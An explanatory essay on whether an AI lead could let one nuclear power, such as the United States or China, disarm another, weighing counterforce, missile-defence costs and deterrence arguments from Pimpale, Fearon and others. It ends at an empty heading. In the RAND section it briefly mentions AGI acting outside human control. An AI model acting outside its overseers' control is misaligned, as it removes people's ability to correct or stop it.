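# How advanced AI could shift power among nuclear-armed states such as China and the United States

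## What nuclear deterrence rests on and what advanced AI could change

The balance of power is the distribution of military and economic strength among states. Nuclear weapons have complicated it since 1945, because a state that is poorer than its rival and would lose a conventional war may still be able to destroy the rival's cities. Artificial intelligence (AI) could shift the balance by making one state's economy and armed forces stronger than another's. It could also weaken the protection that nuclear weapons give the poorer state. Most writing on the subject concerns China and the United States, which lead in AI and both have nuclear weapons, with Russia as the third large nuclear power.

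### Deterrence and the second strike

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that deterrence limits how far states can coerce each other. Rivalry and pressure continue within that limit. The closer a demand comes to threatening a rival's territory or the survival of its government, the higher the risk of nuclear war, and the outcome then depends less on which side is stronger than on which will accept more risk. Winter-Levy gives Russia as an example. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's and American conventional forces are far superior, yet the United States has little leverage over Russia on the issues Russia cares about most.

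To get this protection, a state must be able to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, which strategists call second-strike capability. The RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter argued this in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), when many people believed that a handful of hydrogen bombs would make any attack on their owner suicidal. One journalist had written that ten bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter even a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter answered that the Soviet Union would aim at the bombers first, and put the chance of one surviving on the ground, even in a very strong shelter, at about one in a million.

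Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force has to clear. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, relay the leaders' decision to retaliate to its crews, reach enemy territory, penetrate the enemy's defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. Retaliation fails if the force fails at any one of these, so an attacker can look for the hurdle the force is least able to clear. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who writes with Winter-Levy, named three ways to prevent a second strike: destroy the weapons, disable the networks that carry the order to fire, or build missile defences that stop the surviving missiles. Each corresponds to one of Wohlstetter's hurdles. Much of the debate about AI and nuclear deterrence is about whether AI could make any of the three work.

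### Two states with hidden missiles

Suppose that states A and B each have 50 nuclear missiles on trucks, which move around and hide in forests and tunnels. A considers attacking B's trucks. Strategists call this counterforce, meaning an attack on an enemy's nuclear weapons and their command systems rather than its cities.

If A has a 90% chance of finding and destroying any given truck, it should expect five of the 50 missiles to survive. If the fate of each truck is independent of the others, the chance that A destroys all 50 is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about half of one percent. That chance rises to about 61% at 99% per truck, and reaching 95% takes 99.9% per truck. A disarming first strike (some authors say "splendid first strike") is a counterforce attack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate, so under this assumption it requires near-certain success against each truck. But the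 trucks' fates may be linked. If they all use the same code, A may find every truck by breaking it, or miss them all if B has since changed the code without A noticing.

Suppose A becomes convinced that B is about to fire. Five warheads on A's cities would be a catastrophe, but fifty would be far worse, so A might attack B's trucks even if it had no hope of destroying them all. This strategy is called damage limitation. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, which Wohlstetter wrote with Henry Rowen in 1959, argues that preparing to fight a general war could not spare the United States from harm but could change "the size of the disaster". According to *The Dynamic Tripolar Strategic Balance*, a summary by Arroyo, Buchanan and colleagues of a December 2025 workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the United States still keeps counterforce damage limitation as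 part of its strategy, with the forces to carry it out, while Russia and China do not. Participants judged that Moscow and Beijing still think themselves vulnerable to American nuclear preemption, even after more than a decade of modernising their forces. That is an American reading of what Russian and Chinese leaders believe, and outsiders have few ways to check it.

B can also launch on warning, which doesn't depend on hiding its missiles. This means firing when sensors report incoming missiles, before any has landed, so that A's warheads hit empty trucks. But B's leaders would have only minutes to decide, and a false alarm could start a war. The United States and Russia try to reduce that danger by requiring two independent kinds of sensor to detect an attack before anyone authorises a launch. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm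 International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that China appears to be building a similar system. The US Department of Defense believes that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and that the alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes.

Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. As long as A cannot find B's trucks, both sides can wait. Once B suspects that A can find 45 of them, B has a reason to fire early, or to let commanders in the field fire without further orders. A can anticipate this, which gives A a reason to strike first. This can happen even if A falls short of 99.9%, and B's belief that A has reached 90% is enough, whether or not it is true.

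### The parts of an arsenal

Real arsenals have more than trucks. Silos are reinforced underground shafts that hold long-range missiles. Satellites can photograph them, so to survive an attack they depend on thick concrete, large numbers and the option of launching quickly. Russia and China have both built road-mobile launchers, the trucks of the example. The United States has not, because, according to Winter-Levy, Americans would not put up with nuclear missiles driving around their cities. Missile submarines spend months under water, where radar cannot reach them. Bombers on the ground are the easiest to destroy, but a government can move them forward in full view as a warning and then call them back.

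The United States can launch nuclear weapons from silos, submarines and bombers, known together as the triad. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the triad began in large part because each armed service wanted a share of the nuclear arsenal. Officials later argued that the three parts make up for each other's weaknesses. The government's 2010 review of nuclear policy described submarines as the most survivable part and bombers as the most useful for signalling. It also said that silo missiles with a single warhead contribute to stability. An attacker must use at least one warhead to destroy one, and so gains nothing from the exchange.

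Another reason to keep several kinds of weapon, and one directly relevant to AI, is that a technical fault or scientific breakthrough may ruin one part of the force but leave the others intact. An attacker who has learned to track submarines must still deal with the silos and bombers, all at about the same time. A state can have a second-strike capability without a triad, as Britain does with submarines alone.

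Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026 show how differently the three largest nuclear powers have built their forces.

| January 2026 | China | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads (on missiles or at bases with operational forces) | 34 | 1,770 | 1,796 |
| Warheads in storage | 586 | 1,930 | 2,604 |
| Military stockpile (deployed plus stored) | 620 | 3,700 | 4,400 |
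| Retired warheads awaiting dismantlement | none | 1,342 | 1,020 |
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 475 | 400 | 324 |
| Launchers for submarine missiles | 72 | 280 | 208 |
| Bombers with a nuclear role | 20 | 65 | 60 |

China also has about 300 launchers for the shorter-range DF-26 missile, and perhaps a third of those launchers have a nuclear role. No treaty now limits any of the three arsenals. New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026.

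*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), written for the Federation of American Scientists, gives the same stockpile figures, but this is not independent confirmation because the same researchers produce both sets. The US estimate can be checked against the government's declassified count of 3,748 warheads for September 2023. China has never published a figure. The estimate of 620 Chinese warheads depends partly on guesswork about three new missile silo fields, because *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) could reach a total above 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos.

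The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Kristensen and colleagues consider this feasible, but note that the projection seems to just extend the growth of 2019 to 2023 and that earlier American projections were badly wrong. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected over 460 for 2020, but the Pentagon's estimate for that year was in the low 200s. China's recent pace is also too slow to reach 1,000 by 2030. It added about 20 warheads in 2025 by SIPRI's estimate, as El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* noted in November 2026, and would have to add 75 to 95 a year. Even with 1,000, China would have only about a quarter as many warheads as the United States or Russia has now, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*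 (2026).

Deterrence depends on how many warheads could survive an attack and reach their targets, and that depends on where they are. About 970 of the deployed American warheads, more than half, are on submarines. China stores nearly all of its warheads separately from the missiles that would carry them, so very few would be ready to fire if a surprise attack came in peacetime. Many more would be ready if the attack came during a crisis that had lasted long enough for crews to load them.

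### AGI, superintelligence and decisive strategic advantage

This debate is often about AI more capable than anything now in use. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. An intelligence explosion would be rapid AI progress driven by AI systems doing AI research, with each generation helping to build a better one. It is the usual explanation of how a lead of a few months could become a very large one.

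Decisive strategic advantage is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let one actor dominate all others. A country could build superintelligence first and still not have this advantage if a rival could destroy its cities in retaliation. Much of the argument is about whether superintelligence would lead to decisive strategic advantage.

As of December 2026 the best AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. They also do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. Kimball (2026) reports in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that leading technologists warned in July that they "could be close to automating AI research". None of this is evidence that AI can find a submarine or a missile truck, because finding them depends on sensors,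 physics and an opponent's countermeasures as well as on intelligence.

### Three routes from AI to national power

*AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), divides the possible effects of AI on relations between states into three groups. It draws on interviews with senior people from the American national security world, none of whom felt able to predict the outcome, and it sets out the open questions without forecasting. The framing comes from one company, which sells AI, but it organizes the subject well.

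The first route is force and its effect on deterrence. Pruet and colleagues are concerned less with AI inside weapons than with AI that speeds up military science. In their hypothetical scenario, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040, navies would have to cope with a century's worth of advances at the old pace, while the United States was still bringing into service a class of twelve missile submarines designed for slower progress. They use the scenario as an illustration rather than a prediction, to show that military planners have only ever had to deal with the historical speed of science.

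AI could also change which resources national power depends on, above all by making computing capacity one of them. It is unclear whether a country with ten times its rival's capacity would make discoveries decisively faster. If AI improves gradually as computing grows, the country behind could still catch up, but if abilities jump at some threshold, even a small lead could matter enormously. Pruet and colleagues also consider the possibility that a country spends too much on the wrong kind of AI and falls behind one that invested more wisely. Total capacity may be a misleading measure, and they suggest measuring how long a government would need to turn its country's computing to national purposes in an emergency.

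The remaining route is a state's understanding of events, including its rivals' secrets. Some secrets are about people, such as what a cabinet said about its war plans, and AI might infer them from patterns of behaviour without any spy or leak. The location of State B's trucks in the earlier example is a secret of this kind, because their crews have habits. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told Pruet and colleagues that enemies may find American forces "because we have patterns in the way we do operations". Other secrets are about nature, and a capable AI could rediscover them on its own. For example, British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography, now a basis of secure communication, and kept it private for years before researchers described it openly.

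Pruet and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI had not yet changed the foundations of national power, either because it was not capable enough or because nobody had found the right way to use so much of it. Analysts disagree about what comes next. Some expect that a state with a large enough lead in AI could find, disable or block its rival's nuclear forces, and so gain a decisive strategic advantage. Others think the weaker state could hide enough weapons, and keep its rival uncertain enough, for deterrence to hold even if the gap in AI were wide. A third group focuses mainly on economic growth and adoption, reasoning that AI is of little use to a state that cannot absorb it. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, made this point in an interview for the OpenAI paper when he said that a feast is no use if "your jaw is wired shut". China has the smaller arsenal, and a central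 concern for its strategists is whether American sensors, precision weapons and missile defences, aided by AI, could leave it unable to retaliate.

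## The argument that an AI lead could defeat nuclear deterrence

The argument that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence is roughly that a state far enough ahead in AI could do decades of weapons research in a few years. It could then find and destroy most of its rival's nuclear forces and shoot down the few missiles that survived, leaving the rival unable to deter it by threatening retaliation. Early versions of the argument relied on superintelligence and included little detail about the weapons. The most detailed version comes from Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Pimpale assumes only AI that can do most engineering and office work, and bases his argument mainly on cost.

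### How a small lead could become a large one

Bostrom set out the idea of decisive strategic advantage in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace (2014) wrote in *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on the book, that Bostrom's account depends on how far the leading project is ahead of the next one. In the historical technology races Bostrom looked at, the leader was between a few months and a few years ahead, which would not normally be enough to dominate the others.

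Accelerating progress could change this. Suppose two countries' AI projects follow the same path six months apart. If AI capability doubles once a year, the leader's AI is always about 1.4 times as capable. If AI starts to speed up its own development and the doubling time falls to a month, the six-month lead equals six doublings, and the leader's AI is 64 times as capable.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in a guest contribution to Grace's post. He wrote that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, and that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. This is a strong argument against a company taking over the world, but a much weaker one against a large state doing so. The United States already produces about a quarter of the world's output, so it would need only a threefold gain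 to match all other countries combined.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to nuclear weapons in June 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that billions of automated scientists would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He mainly compared this to the 1991 Gulf War, when he estimated that the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a lead of months might be enough if the intelligence explosion were fast.

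Aschenbrenner also thought it likely that the advantage would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents". He argued that better sensors would locate the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones would sabotage weapons on the ground, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War only shows what a technological lead does against conventional forces such as tanks. His example for missile defence is Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99% of some 300 missiles and drones. At that rate about three would get through, and although three conventional warheads do little damage to a country, three nuclear warheads could destroy three cities.

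### Wonder weapons, and what happens if deterrence holds

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND were more cautious. In February 2025 they named five problems that AGI might pose for national security. Mitre presented them to a Senate subcommittee the next month in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). The one closest to Aschenbrenner's claim is a "wonder weapon" that gives a decisive advantage to whoever gets it first. Mitre's example is AI so good at finding flaws in enemy networks that its owner could launch a cyberattack and leave the victim unable to launch one in return. This falls well short of disarming a nuclear power, since a country that can no longer retaliate in cyberspace may still have its nuclear-armed submarines.

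AGI might also change the balance of power without any single weapon, for example by making it easier to find forces than to hide them, or by letting large numbers of cheap weapons beat a few precise ones. Mitre thinks that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it for such shifts. The other problems on the list are that AGI might coach non-experts in making weapons of mass destruction, that it might act outside human control, and that the race to build it might be destabilising whatever the technology can do. In a later talk, which the research firm NSI (2025) summarised under the same title, Mitre stressed that progress on one problem may make another worse. For example, a government that hurries to get a wonder weapon first gives its rivals a reason to act before it succeeds.

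In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib are unsure whether AGI would break nuclear deterrence, but they argue that the answer matters more than who wins the race to build AGI. If deterrence survives, the winner will not "rule the world". It could win proxy wars, and might start more of them, because nuclear powers don't usually risk their own cities over someone else's territory. If the United States lost the race, it could no longer police the globe and probably could not stop China from expanding in the South China Sea, but it could still deter an invasion of its own territory.

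If AGI does break deterrence, they expect great danger no matter which state is ahead. One state could demand tribute from the others or annex them, and states that saw this coming would take desperate precautions. If only the president can order a launch, killing the president could prevent retaliation, so a government that feared assassination by drone might give launch authority to more people. It might build a "dead hand", a system that fires automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the order. It could even threaten to detonate a hidden nuclear stockpile on its own soil, hoping that the prospect of nuclear winter would deter the attacker. Missile defences could not stop this because the weapons would be detonated without being launched.

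Goldstein and Salib doubt that AGI could easily disarm a nuclear power. The weapons are old technology and are not on a network, so nobody can hack them directly. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the systems for sending launch orders may be more vulnerable.

### What a disarming strike would take

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists six conditions that an attacker would have to meet together. Its strike must arrive too fast for the victim to launch on warning, or it must disable the warning system. It must find and sink the missile submarines within minutes of each other, and find the mobile launchers and track them long enough to hit them. It must destroy every silo, which takes almost a direct hit on each, and shoot down whatever the victim still manages to fire. Its leaders must also be willing to break the taboo on using nuclear weapons,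 knowing that fallout from a standard counterforce plan could kill tens of millions of people.

Pimpale argues that these conditions have held until now because overcoming them at the necessary scale costs too much, not because physics forbids it. Some historical evidence supports this. The longer *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* cites a secret American study from 1983, which concluded that under generous assumptions the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. It also cites a 2006 analysis in which the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press counted 799 aim points in a Russia at low alert and allotted 2,890 warheads to them, far more than the United States now has deployed. More accurate missiles would reduce the number needed, but a strike on this scale would still require a large building programme.

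The taboo against using nuclear weapons is hard to reconcile with the claim that a first strike would have few drawbacks for the attacker. Pimpale responds that missiles accurate to within a few metres could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce the deaths from millions to tens of thousands. Leaders might be more willing to consider such a strike, but they would still be using hundreds of nuclear weapons and relying on the other country having none left.

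A leader in AI would spend its savings on several huge projects at once. Pimpale proposes dense constellations of radar and laser satellites to find submarines and trucks, and underwater drones to keep track of each submarine. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down the missiles that survived. Even if a country could afford these systems, they might not work against a rival trying to defeat them.

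The attacker's task is much easier in peacetime. Silos don't move, and Russia and China keep most of their mobile launchers in garrisons, so only a handful of submarines at sea would be hard to find. Pimpale therefore considers a surprise attack the most feasible kind.

### Whether aerospace could become ten times cheaper

Pimpale forecasts that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware by a factor of about ten, reasoning that most aerospace spending goes to intellectual work. A 2021 study by the computer scientist Edward Felten and colleagues gave aerospace manufacturing a score of 0.519 for exposure to AI, which puts it at the 70th percentile of all industries, about level with real estate. The score measures how far the industry's work overlaps with what AI can do, not how much cheaper its products would become.

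The company accounts are more useful. Pimpale took spending figures for two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, from their filings with the US financial regulator.

| Type of spending | Share at the two companies | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28–48% | mostly engineers' pay and analysis, with some fuel, hardware and test sites |
| Selling, general and administrative | 21–22% | finance, legal work, contracts, compliance |
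| Cost of revenues | 31–51% | technicians, manufacturing and test engineers, materials, purchased parts |

If AI did all the research and administration for free, spending would fall to between 31% and 51% of its former level, and the product would be two to three times cheaper. Making it ten times cheaper would also require cutting the cost of revenues, which includes welding and metal, by a factor of three to five.

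Pimpale replies that suppliers' prices also mostly cover engineering. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. The rest pays for design and testing. But star trackers are expensive partly because manufacturers sell too few of them to spread those costs. An order for tens of thousands would lower the price, even for a state behind in AI.

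The cost of military equipment may fall further, since it carries extra paperwork and needs engineers with security clearances. One American interceptor against long-range missiles cost about $70 million in 2011, and Pimpale expects AI to help bring this down to about $3 million. However, Pimpale also estimates that a company like SpaceX could build the same interceptor for a quarter of the price without AI, so AI would account for only the remaining sixfold drop. Each interceptor also needs a silo costing about $21 million, mostly for manual labour and materials that AI would do little to reduce. Including the silo, the total would fall from $91 million to $24 million, which is less than a fourfold drop. The drop would be larger if many interceptors shared a launch site, as Pimpale suggests.

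### The cost-exchange ratio

The cost-exchange ratio is what one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends on weapons. For missile defence, it is the price of an interceptor times the number needed to stop one missile, divided by the price of the missile.

In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. The state building interceptors spends $10 for every $1 its rival spends on missiles, so it loses the race. If AI reduces the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, the defender spends only 10 cents for every dollar its rival spends and can keep up with any number of missiles. These round numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the assumptions. In the table, the leader is the state ahead in AI and the follower is its rival.

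| Case | Follower's missile | Leader's interceptor | Interceptors per missile | Leader's cost per $1 of missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale's starting prices | $1 million | $10 million | 1 | $10 |
| Interceptor 100 times cheaper (Pimpale) | $1 million | $100,000 | 1 | $0.10 |
| Interceptor 10 times cheaper | $1 million | $1 million | 1 | $1 |
| Interceptor 100 times cheaper, missile 10 times cheaper | $100,000 | $100,000 | 1 | $1 |
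| Both 100 times cheaper | $10,000 | $100,000 | 1 | $10 |
| Interceptor 100 times cheaper, 32 needed per missile | $1 million | $100,000 | 32 | $3.20 |

Pimpale's example assumes the interceptor becomes a hundred times cheaper, but the forecast is for ten times, which would only bring the two sides level. If the follower's costs fall as far as the leader's, the leader is no better off than before.

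The figure of 32 interceptors is based on current performance. An American interceptor has about a 55% chance of stopping a warhead, so four have about a 96% chance if each attempt is independent. At four per warhead, a missile with eight warheads would require 32 interceptors, and the chance of stopping all eight would still be only about 72%. Pimpale expects the number of interceptors needed to fall with better designs that each carry many small kill vehicles, the part that hits the warhead.

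Interceptors in orbit have a different problem, because at any moment nearly all of them are over the wrong part of the Earth. Pimpale uses a figure of 10,000 in orbit to stop one missile, and 100,000 to stop ten fired in quick succession from one place, as a submarine might. If each interceptor costs $100,000 to build and $100,000 to launch, the larger constellation costs about $20 billion. The United States could easily afford that, since it spends over $800 billion a year on defence. But the leader would need another $2 billion of interceptors for every missile added to the salvo, and two submarines firing side by side would double the cost. Pimpale recognises this and answers that submarines travelling together are easier to find.

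The table leaves out the leader's large advantage of striking first. If its strike destroys nine missiles in ten, the follower must buy ten to have one left, so each surviving missile has in effect cost $10 million. Even at 32 interceptors per missile, the leader would then spend only 32 cents on interceptors for each dollar the follower spends on missiles, not counting the cost of the strike. Pimpale therefore thinks missile defence should be tested against a few dozen surviving missiles rather than a full arsenal, which would probably still defeat it. The argument thus depends on both cheap interceptors and a very successful first strike.

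A rich state can also win when offsetting a rival's spending costs more than the rival spends. The United States might accept paying $3.20 to offset each dollar of Russian spending because its economy is so much larger, but it could not do the same against China.

### A large lead that lasts for years

Pimpale estimates that a state would need two to five years to go from a sufficient lead in AI to a usable first-strike capability, with three to five years of construction for the missile defences alone. Pimpale puts the American lead over China at about seven months in 2026, and is very unsure which country would be ahead in the 2030s, because slower progress in AI would give China more time to benefit from its larger industry. If the follower gets equivalent AI seven months after the leader, its missiles will start to get cheaper long before the leader has finished building, so the lead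 would have to grow for the leader to gain a usable first-strike capability.

The lead might grow if the better AI is also better at developing AI, or if governments restrict the movement of researchers and secrets between companies. But in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an earlier essay, Pimpale notes that present systems need long training runs. Going from human-level AI to strong superintelligence would probably take months or years, and several projects could do it at the same time. Companies also commonly copy each other. When OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, its competitors had the same technique within a generation of models. A follower can also train its own model on the answers of a better one, as Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing, or try to steal the model.

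AI would have to speed up the development of hardware as well as software, and there is little evidence yet on whether it can. Pruet and colleagues found very few measurements of how much AI accelerates science, and none that would support a forecast. Pimpale considers manufacturing the largest technical uncertainty. AI may be able to design a cheap interceptor, but building hundreds of thousands on time depends on factory workers' unwritten know-how.

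Another problem is that the plan works best as a surprise attack in peacetime, yet the leader cannot hide a hundred thousand interceptors in orbit. A follower that watched them go up for several years could send its submarines to sea, disperse its trucks, and build more silos, decoys and tunnels. Pimpale accepts that this would help at first, but claims that a leader with better AI could answer each countermeasure faster and more cheaply than the follower could invent the next. That requires the follower to stay behind for the whole contest, and the leader to be confident that the follower has stayed behind.

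### Leverage without a strike

The leader may not have to attack. If the follower's government believed that it would lose a nuclear war and could do little damage in return, it might give way in a dispute, such as one over Taiwan, or accept an unfavorable treaty. Pimpale expects the leader to bargain based on the strength it will have later, so its demands could seem too large for its lead at the time. They might include minerals, access to markets, or a larger share of resources in space. The follower might still agree if it expected worse terms in a few years.

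Only some capabilities can produce this kind of leverage. A government can reveal a constellation of missile interceptors and still use it afterwards. But if it proved that it had a way into its rival's command network, the rival would close it. A leader whose advantage depends on such secrets can only hint at it, and the rival may not be able to tell the hint from a bluff.

A state that was behind in AI would find it hard to tell whether its rival had built superintelligence. In 1949 American and British aircraft picked up radioactive particles from the first Soviet nuclear test, and some officials in Washington still refused to believe the test had happened. A writer for the Modern War Institute at West Point notes that superintelligence would probably leave no such trace. For this reason, Mitre told the Senate that states' beliefs about AGI could matter as much as its actual capabilities.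 In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney estimates a roughly 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. However, Delaney also thinks many influential people in China doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence at all.

The follower's fear could also work against the leader. A follower that expects to lose its deterrent in five years has reason to build more warheads now and to put its missiles on launch on warning, and both would make a disarming strike harder. It may also doubt that the leader would actually attack. Delaney distinguishes an advantage that makes victory nearly certain from one that also spares the winner almost all losses. A leader with only the first kind could defeat its rival and still lose a city or two, and a follower that knew this might refuse its demands.

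## The argument that nuclear weapons will still protect the weaker state

On the opposing view, a state far behind in AI could still keep a stronger rival from conquering it, as long as it could destroy some of the rival's cities. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues this in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Winter-Levy and Lalwani came to a similar conclusion in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, which the Bulgarian news site Fakti republished that year as *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*. Fearon claims only that AI will not greatly increase a state's ability to take large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed one. But his claim covers every level of AI, from current models to superintelligence, and does not depend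 on when each arrives.

### Wrestling matches and auctions

Before 1945, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could do as it liked with the enemy's population. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s that nuclear weapons removed this step, and that this mattered more than the size of the explosions. Fearon starts from the same point. If the losing side can still destroy the winner's cities, victory on the battlefield no longer settles the dispute.

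Fearon compares the older kind of war to a wrestling match, which the bigger or more skilful side can win even if it cares less about the prize, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by raising the risk of nuclear war, or in the extreme case by using a few weapons, and the side willing to go further gets its way. Conventional strength still matters, but how much each side cares about the issue matters at least as much.

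Suppose state A leads in AI and wants a province that belongs to state B. On an arbitrary scale, each state would lose 100 in a nuclear war, and the province is worth 2 to A and 20 to B. A should accept at most about a 2% risk of nuclear war to get the province, while B should accept up to about 20% to keep it, so B can raise the risk beyond what A should accept. These limits stay the same if AI makes A's army ten times stronger. But if AI lets A destroy most of B's missiles in a first strike, reducing A's loss in a nuclear war to 10, A can accept about a 20% risk, as much as B can.

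Experts have long disagreed about whether a partly successful first strike would reduce A's costs that much. The American strategy of damage limitation assumes that it would. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that academics mostly think it would not, because even 10% of Russia's or China's weapons would devastate the United States. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) agrees with the academics, arguing that a larger or better arsenal does not give the advantage in a crisis that American strategists expect. If the academics are right, the cost to A in the example stays close to 100 even if only a few warheads land.

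### What North Korea shows

North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, 7% of the United States' and 2% of China's. Winter-Levy and Lalwani put the American economy at almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. Fearon points out that before nuclear weapons, a country like this could not have held out against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Now it can deter an invasion by itself, and America's thousands of extra warheads do not change that. The United States has also been unable to make Kim Jong Un's government stop building nuclear weapons. Kim probably cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him, so he can prevail by accepting risks that they would not.

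If an economy 1,000 times larger than North Korea's does not make it possible for the United States to conquer that country, faster growth from AI should not make conquest of a nuclear-armed state possible either. But North Korea is imperfect evidence for this. It is also protected by conventional weapons that could bombard Seoul and by a defence treaty with China, and nobody invaded it between the end of the Korean War in 1953 and its first nuclear test in 2006. In addition, the United States has not turned its wealth into a reliable way of disarming North Korea, whereas Pimpale argues that AI would make it affordable to disarm a state with a much larger arsenal.

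### Limits on what any AI could do

In debates about superintelligence, one side can keep inventing new powers for the AI. Fearon calls this Calvinball, after a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. If AI could hack the networks that carry launch orders, a government could disconnect them from all outside networks. If AI could then brainwash or blackmail the people who run them, Fearon has no answer, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among that country's five biggest problems. If AI is assumed to be able to do anything physics allows, there is no defence against it, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI research everywhere. Racing to build such an AI first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with those powers.

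Fearon therefore considers what no AI could do, such as break the laws of physics or predict a random choice without the relevant information. If a general picks a plan of attack by tossing a coin in a private room, an AI cannot know the result until the order goes out. Similarly, if a missile crew draws lots to choose one of 20 tunnels for its truck, an attacker that cannot see the truck has to strike all 20. However, this only prevents the attacker from predicting where the truck will go. If a satellite detects the truck entering a tunnel, the attacker can ignore the other 19.

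Fearon also doubts that any AI could predict whether the United States and China will be at war in 2028, because that depends on too many small interactions that nobody can observe. A disarming strike would be similarly hard to predict because it takes thousands of steps, each relying on people or equipment that may fail, and nobody can rehearse the whole thing. A national air traffic system is also very complex, but it runs every day, so its engineers learn from its failures. An attacker planning a nuclear first strike has only models and simulations. AI might improve them, but it would be very hard to tell whether it had done so or had made them badly misleading.

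A simple calculation shows how much the lack of testing matters. If a strike requires 1,000 independent steps and each works 99.9% of the time, the chance that they all work is about 37%. If each works 99.99% of the time, the chance is about 90%. The attacker would want to know which reliability its steps had, but even 1,000 tests of each step might not reveal it, because a step that works 99.9% of the time has a 37% chance of passing all 1,000.

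A real plan would have backups, so it could survive some failures. An attacker could also rehearse more of the plan than Fearon suggests. For example, it could track a rival's trucks for years and check its predictions against later photographs. But it could not rehearse what the rival would do once the attack began. Edward Geist of RAND goes further than Fearon, claiming that no possible computer could combine the sensor data needed to find every weapon.

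The remaining limit is the time organisations need to change. Even if an AI designs an excellent drone swarm, someone still has to build the factories, and the armed forces have to work out how to use it. That takes thousands of decisions by people with different knowledge and goals. This is probably the weakest of Fearon's limits, since AI and robots might take over much of the work. Fearon answers, at least for a first strike, that automating the work would add a lot of hardware and software that could also fail.

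### Bombs that do not arrive by missile

Even a perfect missile defence would not make a country safe from nuclear attack. Fearon suggests that a rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into the country's cities in advance, or release underwater drones from merchant ships near its ports. Smugglers already get huge volumes of drugs across guarded borders, and in 2025 Ukraine smuggled attack drones deep into Russia. A rival could also hide weapons on the seabed or in remote orbits. If AI made missile submarines easy to find in the oceans, they could move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy navies could not reach them.

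The best evidence that states would do such things is Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing to carry a nuclear weapon over very long distances. Russia seems to have pursued it partly because it worried about American missile defences. Bombs hidden in a rival's cities are a less convincing option. The government that put them there would have little control over them, and their discovery could start the war they were supposed to prevent. They would also deter a rival only if it knew about them, but announcing them would set off a search. Even so, an attacker could not rule them out, so it could not be sure that its missile defences had made it safe.

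### What a president would have to believe

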